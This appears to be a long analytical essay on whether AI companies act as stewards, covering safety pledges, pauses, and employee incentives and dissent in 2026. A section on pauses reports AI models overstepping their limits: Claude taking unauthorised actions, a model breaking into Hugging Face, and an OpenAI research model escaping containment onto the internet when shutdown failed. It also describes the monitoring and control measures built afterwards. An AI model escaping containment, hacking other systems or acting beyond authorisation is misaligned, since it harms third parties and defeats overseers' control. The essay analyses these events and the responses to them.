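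In the latest index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores combine risk assessment with governance, transparency and frameworks, and do not certify that any model is safe.

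The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for judging whether developers broke their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and had gradually reversed bans on military uses since 2024. Anthropic's rewrite was therefore part of a wider retreat, but it attracted most of the attention because Anthropic had done the most to present its promise as a model for others.

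### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

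More than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the signatories as a group that rarely agrees about AI, ranging from safety researchers to people who want to build it as fast as possible. They included Oliver Hart, one of the economists who developed the theory of amoral drift. A few signatories have founded AI companies, but most have no obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

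Anthropic announced the February rewrite and defended it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better fits the 2025 change to the security standard, which Anthropic made in a footnote but did record in its log. The organisers singled out Anthropic because, in their view, it, unlike its rivals, presents itself as a safety company. It is reasonable to hold Anthropic to its own claims for that reason, but this is not evidence that it is less safe than its competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute's index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, which is consistent because the ranking was relative and the top company can still fall well short of safe.

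Dario Amodei had answered most of these charges four weeks earlier, in a reply to Calvin. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, including holding back a powerful model for about four months. Amodei called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for everyone, and argued that it works only if that company is at the frontier. He defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress in which it blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration.

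The reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic never gives anything up, but a weaker answer to the complaint about the pause. Sacrifices that a company chooses and times itself do not replace one it promised to make under stated conditions, because other people can rely on a promise.

### Does one company's pause achieve anything?

The February rewrite and Amodei's reply both rest on the claim that a careful developer does more good by staying in the race than by dropping out. Later in November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that because a sizable number of developers can build AI, the size of the risk depends on how they build it. A calculation with invented numbers shows what must be true for this argument to justify breaking a promise to pause.

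Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and each of its three rivals has a 4% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the four causes a catastrophe in a given year is 12.4%. If the careful developer pauses, that chance falls only to 11.5%. But the pause might make the rivals more dangerous, because they would lose its research and feel less pressure to copy its safeguards. If each rival's risk rises to 4.5%, the total becomes 12.9%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had not paused.

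The result depends heavily on the developer's estimate of its own risk. If that risk is 1%, pausing does harm once each rival's risk rises above about 4.3%. If the developer is no more careful than its rivals, and its own risk is also 4%, pausing does harm only if their risk rises above 5.3%. Any developer can believe it is more careful than the others, but if they all believe this, at least some of them are wrong.

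The calculation also leaves out what others would learn from a pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it would be a credible signal of danger and could prompt governments to act. Suppose a pause led to rules that cut each rival's risk to 2%, bringing the total down to 5.9%. Even if the rivals otherwise became more dangerous, as before, the pause would be worthwhile if it had at least about a 7% chance of producing such rules. Nobody knows the true chance, but a pause over catastrophic risk by a company worth more than a trillion dollars would be hard to ignore.

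Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement, raises a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under the username So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it worse, but he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This objection accepts much of the argument from competition, but it implies that a company that says it is racing only because it must should be working very hard to end the race.

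### Weak motives or a race?

The record as a whole has two possible explanations. Developers may never have cared enough about their promises to make sacrifices for them, or they may have cared but been in a race where keeping a promise achieves little unless rivals do the same. Both predict that developers will drop the most burdensome promises first, so Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

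If competition fully explained why AI developers break safety promises, they would still keep the ones that are useful whatever their rivals do. Alignment research is one example, since its results would help OpenAI control its own models even if nobody else did any. Yet OpenAI apparently gave its alignment team far less computing power than it had pledged. Safety reports are another example, and they require far fewer resources. Competition probably explains why Google hurried to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not why it could not publish the safety report the same day. Both cases suggest that the companies gave these promises low priority, though not necessarily that nobody at either company cared.

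The race explanation fits Anthropic better. It published its exception for rivals years before it abandoned the promise, explained the change openly, and kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it could maintain alone. It had put those safeguards in place in 2025 as a precaution, when it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, whereas a company with weak motives would have held off. But competition alone does not explain the timing. Anthropic changed its rules before a rival had forced it to, and shortly after it became hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its own thresholds.

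Lobbying is another test, because a developer trapped in a race should welcome rules that bind all developers. Anthropic's record here is also mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. In October 2026, however, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with Congress was leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no bill, given how many state laws it would have overridden. Calvin complained that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February, when it dropped its promise to stop on its own on the grounds that this would work only if someone could stop every developer.

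## When have AI developers given up money or speed for safety?

In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed training its next model although no rule required it to. OpenAI had stopped some of its training twice in the months before. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon because it would not let the US military use its models without limits. These decisions are the strongest evidence that AI developers act as stewards, but how strong depends on whether a purely self-interested company would have done the same.

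### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that reveals something about whoever makes it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A degree can show that someone is able even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if studying is harder for less able people. Similarly, an AI developer's restraint is evidence of concern for the public only if a company without that concern would not have shown it.

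Let *C* be what a company loses by holding back, and *B* what it gains, for example through a better reputation or fewer lawsuits. A purely selfish company holds back if *B* is greater than *C*. A steward of the public also counts the benefit to outsiders, *V*, with some weight *w*, and holds back if *B* + *wV* is greater than *C*. Restraint therefore distinguishes a steward from a selfish company only when *C* lies between *B* and *B* + *wV*.

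Suppose a delay would bring a company goodwill worth $200 million and spare outsiders $4 billion in harm. A selfish company would pay up to $200 million for the delay, while a steward that gives outsiders' losses a quarter of the weight of its own would pay up to $1.2 billion. Both would accept a delay that costs $100 million, but only the steward would accept one that costs $700 million.

Now suppose the company's model has just broken into somebody else's computers. Customers are nervous, and officials are threatening to step in. The company's own gain from a delay rises to $1 billion, so even the selfish company will pay $700 million for it. Restraint before an incident is therefore better evidence of stewardship than restraint after one.

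Outsiders rarely know these amounts, but they can still estimate how likely stewards and other companies are to hold back. Suppose an observer thinks a developer has a 50% chance of being a steward. If 90% of stewards and 30% of other companies would hold back before any incident, seeing the developer do so raises that chance to 75%. If 95% of stewards and 80% of others would hold back after an incident, seeing it then raises the chance only to 54%. Carrying on as usual after an incident would be much more revealing, because it would lower the chance to 20%.

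Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Because both companies were complying with government requirements, neither case is evidence about their motives.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic asked for assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

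In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

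The business directly at stake was modest. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and xAI. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because defence contractors may have to stop using Claude in their military work, and other customers may not want a supplier that is fighting the government. Rivals that work with the Pentagon can take the business it loses.

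Anthropic's leaders chose to refuse, and they may have had selfish reasons. Military use of an unreliable model could end in a scandal. A principled stand also helps with hiring, which matters a lot in an industry with few top researchers. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down.

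These reasons explain Anthropic's first refusal better than its later conduct. The company may have underestimated how harshly the government would retaliate, but it knew the consequences once the Pentagon had imposed the designation. It still went to court, although it could probably have improved its position by dropping the two limits. The choice was not entirely selfless, because giving way by then would also have damaged its reputation, but a company interested only in revenue would have been strongly tempted to settle. Anthropic had also taken its position without an accident forcing it to.

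The refusal is weaker evidence about whom Anthropic serves. Anthropic objected to two uses, and reviewers for the AI Safety Index had already listed it among the developers that had gradually loosened their bans on military work. The government also has a stronger claim than a company to represent the public, because Americans elected it. A supporter of the Pentagon would say that a private firm should not decide how a democracy defends itself. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the public may need protection from its own government when it comes to mass surveillance. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, which is a large part of stewardship, but people who want different things from their military will disagree about whether the principle was the public's.

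### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several voluntary measures at once, and some headlines treated the delay in training as a delay in releasing a finished model. They affect different parts of the business:

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of pretraining | The first large stage of training for its next model, from November until at least January | Other research, including smaller experiments |
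| Pause on general release | New frontier models, until Anthropic improves the filters that catch misuse | Sales of models already on the market |
| 14-day wait | The use of each new frontier model in research on more capable successors | The same research with older models |

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

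Amodei said the pretraining delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. The financial cost depends on what the model would have earned. If it would have added $20 billion a year to revenue, launching it six weeks late would cost about $2.3 billion.

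Anthropic also reassigned staff, which is harder to fake than a change of schedule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work indefinitely, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were leaving model-building teams to join them. While they do that work, Anthropic cannot use them to build the next model.

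Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That added over $70 billion to the value of a company already worth more than a trillion, and more than $7 billion on paper to the founders' combined stake of about 10%. If investors were reacting to the delay, *B* may have been larger than *C*, and a selfish company would have done the same. But one morning's share price is poor evidence of what moved it, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei also could not have been sure beforehand how the market would respond.

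Anthropic may also have had other selfish reasons. Model weights are among its most valuable property, so guarding them protects its shareholders as well as the public. The announcement came less than two weeks after the shares began trading, when more than 1,000 people had already signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift while calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects regulation has a reason to look responsible while politicians write the rules.

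Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed by delaying. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computing power on the later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot see the original schedule, so they cannot rule this out. Another reader replied that an employee would be tempted to expose a false claim this public. That makes outright deception unlikely, but a company could still choose a convenient time to pause. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down without falling further behind its main rival.

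Even so, the delay is better evidence than most of what AI developers offer. Anthropic acted before any incident with the new model, gave up time it could have used to compete, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original six-week delay, particularly if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

The release pause is harder to assess. Anthropic found that its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models, and it delayed some launches. The delay protects the public from cyberattacks that use the models and Anthropic from blame for them. How much revenue Anthropic gives up depends on how long the pause lasts, and Amodei tied its end to better filters rather than a date.

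### How much time do the measures buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that delaying a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. The forecasters assumed that pretraining would stop for six weeks while other research went on, which makes the delay to progress much shorter than six weeks. As a rough example, suppose the next model would have made Anthropic's researchers 10% faster. Without it, they take 42 days to do work that would otherwise take about 38, so they lose about four days. When training starts, it can use what they learned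 in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low, and all such forecasts are very uncertain.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice, because Anthropic would repeat it with every model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay AI able to automate that research fully by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

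Both estimates for the wait assume that the practice continues, but Amodei has so far adopted it only as an experiment. The wait would be most useful if AI were doing most of the research, but two weeks without the newest model could then lose a company its lead. A company that still waited would be giving very good evidence that it prioritizes safety.

The two-to-three-day figure, sometimes used to dismiss the pretraining delay, measures how much safety the public gets, not how much the company gives up. A developer could lose billions of dollars on a late product while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay would then be credible evidence of good intentions but do little for safety. The figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Better security could stop a thief from copying the model, which would be useful even if the technology arrived on almost the same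 day.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much AI development needs to slow down. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and an international agreement, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A steward could sincerely hold either view. On Lifland's view, though, Anthropic's sacrifice is real but far too small for the danger the company describes.

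### Pauses after something went wrong

Developers paused more work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their models had done things that nobody authorised.

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents that it disclosed in July | Riskier training environments and some cybersecurity tests for unreleased models | Several weeks for most training; some environments were still off on 1 September |
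| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models it meant to release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

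OpenAI's conduct shows how much an incident changes the incentives. In early July, it resumed cybersecurity tests within days of its models crashing an internal server. After the break-in at Hugging Face became known, Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The danger existed both times, but by the time of the pause it had harmed another company and drawn wide public attention.

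The August pause was expensive for OpenAI and delayed its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research systems "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That expense continues now that the pause has ended, and OpenAI could have used the computing power for research or customers.

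Of the two reasons for the August pause, OpenAI's safety framework is the better evidence of stewardship. The framework already had a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and on 7 August the company concluded that Astra might meet it. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring without waiting for Astra to attack anyone. A company acting in bad faith could have kept running tests until it found a reason to doubt the result. But the Hugging Face break-in had just shown what such models could do, and we can't tell how OpenAI would have applied the threshold without it. The restraint was also short. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and set out the safeguards for its release. The model was on the market by 11 September.

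Some of OpenAI's caution may reflect a shortage of computing power rather than concern for safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that cannot serve its customers gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the same chips to serve them. This explanation fits OpenAI's caution in the autumn better than its caution in August, when Astra was not yet on sale.

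The second pause followed a more direct failure. An internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's emergency shutdown did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI went eleven days without training or evaluating its best models, which was expensive. But a purely selfish company would probably have stopped too, because it could not be sure of switching off its own models, and carrying on could have cost it far more.

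OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a week after the escape, reveals more about its priorities. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the news came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of caution was useful. But OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was that same day, and it is one of the best occasions to launch a model. OpenAI gave up that opportunity because of what the model might do, although the earlier incidents had made everyone more alert to the risk.

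Anthropic's summer pauses deserve about the same modest credit as OpenAI's. Anthropic had argued earlier that it would not need to pause if developers followed its safety rules, then stopped some training after its own models took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. Each team had to meet security targets before it could return to its old job. The response was sensible and costly, but an ordinary business would also tighten security after an incident like this.

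The controls that OpenAI introduced after its pauses may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes frontier training that runs without live internet access. The company's strongest models continually look for gaps in their containment so that staff can close those gaps. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the system breaks down. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

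OpenAI built these controls after an escape, so the decision to build them is weak evidence of stewardship. Keeping them could become stronger evidence, because they will still slow research after the public has forgotten the incident. OpenAI's commitment will be tested when a rival is ahead and a review is delaying a launch. For now, OpenAI has left itself room to stop short of full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

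Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its decisions forced by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. This description is fair, and it also fits OpenAI.

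## Do employees of AI companies act as a check on their leaders?

A company's own staff can put pressure on its leaders in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Employees learn about a failed safety test long before the public does, and AI companies cannot quickly replace their best researchers. Staff have sometimes used that power to change what their leaders did, mostly on narrow matters where the company gave up little. On larger questions, many of those who publicly opposed their leaders had already left the company.

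Stewardship theory relies on staff who care about the work, know what the company is doing and feel able to contradict its leaders. At AI companies, money complicates employees' commitment to the work, and contracts have at times left them less informed and less able to speak up.

### What employees stand to gain

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each. More than 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to HODL FM, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The sale was more than twice the total of the company's earlier staff sales since 2021, which Mascarenhas put at nearly $3 billion in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires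 when they sell their shares, though most must wait until spring.

Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to look after it, but the same reason can lead them to play down flaws in its models. Suppose an engineer with $11 million in her employer's shares finds a flaw in a new model. Fixing it would delay the release, lower the share price by 5% and spare outsiders $2 billion in harm. The delay would cost her $550,000, and she would probably get none of the benefit. An engineer without shares could recommend the delay without losing this money.

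Owning shares can also give employees a reason to protect the public. A disaster that ruined the company would ruin its shareholders too, so an engineer who owns shares has good reason to prevent accidents for which the company would be blamed. Shares constrain her most while she cannot yet sell them, and once she has sold them she can better afford to resign or speak out.

OpenAI's cap on profits, which also applied to employees, once limited this incentive. When OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, Altman told staff that the company was moving to a normal structure "where everyone has stock", as Latsonas (2026) recounts in *The Punctilio of Humanity*.

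The timing of share sales can matter as much as their size. When most of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023, they were waiting for a sale of up to $1 billion in stock. Plans for the sale resumed after he returned, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Many of the signatories stood to lose a good deal of money if he stayed away, though this does not prove that anyone signed for that reason.

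A company can also make leaving expensive without threatening anyone, by favoring current employees in share sales. Fortune (2024) reported that in a December 2024 sale, OpenAI let each eligible current employee sell up to $10 million in shares but guaranteed former employees only $2 million.

Anthropic's leaders seem to recognise the problem. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is sensible, but candidates lose nothing by saying they would accept that outcome, and some applicants spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

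Donations are better evidence. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for giving away their shares, and they have pledged roughly $23 billion, according to estimates in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. For each share pledged, Anthropic adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's prospectus calls it a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent.

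People who give away their shares are less likely to be working for personal wealth, but they may still want the share price to rise. If a longer-serving employee donates one share, her charity receives four, so a $10 rise in the price adds $40 to the gift. If she believes the charity saves lives, she has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly. The same is true of the founders. Their pledge makes them less tempted by a high bid from a reckless buyer only if they care less about the money they give away than about the money they keep.

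### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. One termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release to keep that equity.

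Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much, so the agreement probably silenced many of those best placed to explain what was going wrong.

After Piper exposed the terms, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Business Insider reported that Vox then published an April 2023 document, with Altman's signature, that set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave OpenAI sweeping powers over it. Other senior executives had signed similar documents, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

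Altman may have signed without reading the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. If so, he did not know how his company treated departing employees, and the executives who did know apparently failed to tell him. Whether or not he read the clause, what happened does not fit the open, trusting workplace that stewardship theory recommends.

OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Former employees had leaked the documents, and they deserve much of the credit for one of the clearest changes that staff have forced on an AI developer. But OpenAI gave up little, since by its own account it had never used its power to cancel vested equity, and keeping that power would have made hiring harder.

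Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those bans against people who raised safety concerns.

### Speaking up from inside

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protection leaves out many of the risks from AI because they involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

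Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Where power distance is low, people should be able to sign such modest requests by name.

Companies have met some of these requests. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that lets staff report concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation. In its safety framework of the same month, Anthropic let employees report breaches anonymously and promised not to use contracts to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But under both policies, a report goes first to the company, and the public seldom learns whether the company acted on it.

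Few internal reports are known to have changed a decision. One was Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's independent directors, which helped persuade them to dismiss Altman. The staff's revolt then helped reverse the dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had received a warning after sharing with board members a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but other employees will have noticed it.

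Anthropic's staff have given better evidence that employees can speak openly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another team leader, Samuel Marks, backed Coxon.

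They said this under their own names a few weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, when most companies would have wanted their employees to stay quiet. The dissent was still fairly safe, because Anthropic's leaders also say that AI may be catastrophic, and Hubinger added that the company was trying its best. An employee who publicly opposed the release of a particular model would test the company's tolerance for dissent much more.

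### Why safety staff have left

People who lose an argument inside a company can leave, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. The table lists the reasons some later leavers gave publicly.

| Who left | When | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | He no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. | The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
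| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | He wanted to work on a project that mattered to him personally. | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | He disagreed with the leaders' priorities, and his team had struggled to get computing power. | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. | Policy research outside the industry |
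| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | He wrote that "the world is in peril". | He hoped to study poetry. |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | He thought both OpenAI and Anthropic were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. | He left the AI industry. |

Leike's account is the most damaging to OpenAI, because he led the team with Sutskever and described a specific failure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about computing power matches what others on the team told Fortune. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, and his later testimony about Altman mostly concerned honesty, so the common assumption that he also left over safety is an inference.

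Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. He had done so for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined for its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His complaint was therefore more about the race between AI companies than about any secret misconduct at Anthropic.

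Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the equity is evidence that he was sincere, although some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt before the listing. It doesn't show that his forecast is right.

Resignations can weaken the check that employees provide. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would resist a reckless release, and 40 of them resign in protest. The share of likely objectors falls from 10% to about 6%, and the next objector has fewer allies. But the company also loses their skills, so the threat of further departures may restrain its leaders, particularly if a rival with a better safety record is hiring. Employees who leave to start their own AI companies add competitors to the race that worried them.

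### Acting together

The clearest case of employees changing an AI developer's business was at Google. In 2018, thousands of staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons. The contract was small by Google's standards, and losing researchers would have hurt the company more. Google dropped the ban on weapons in 2025.

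A similar protest in 2026 achieved less. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon, taking business that Anthropic had lost by refusing to loosen its restrictions. The letter may have influenced the deal's terms.

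Former employees can oppose a company more freely than current ones. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate OpenAI's mission. They also said that OpenAI's leaders had used that control to recruit staff and had assured staff it was critical. A year earlier, they might have risked their equity by saying so, under the old exit agreements.

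Less than a month later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. The brief probably helped, since the court and the public learned from it what the company had promised its staff. But the attorneys general deserve more of the credit.

The largest petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, came in July 2026. On its first day, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down immediately.

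The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The letter is therefore good evidence that many staff and leaders fear losing control of the race, but it does little to show that staff restrain leaders, because it contains no requests to their employers. It could become a restraint if a company later lobbied against the tools its chief executive had requested.

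Employees have been most successful when they demanded something specific that leaders could grant without falling behind a rival. In 2023, OpenAI employees protected Sam Altman when the board's decision to fire him threatened their team, their shares and the company. A demand to hold back a valuable model for months would be more like the OpenAI case than the successful demands, because it would put the employees' own wealth at risk.

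Griffin (2025) is more hopeful. In *Who should control AI?*, she argues that employees have held OpenAI to account far better than its nonprofit has, and that the employees of AI companies should elect the boards. Her model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose employees can hold shares with ten votes each. Other shares carry one vote, so employees can control the company with just over 9% of the shares. Employees of the delivery company UPS have used the same arrangement to keep 64% of the votes with about 15% of the shares.

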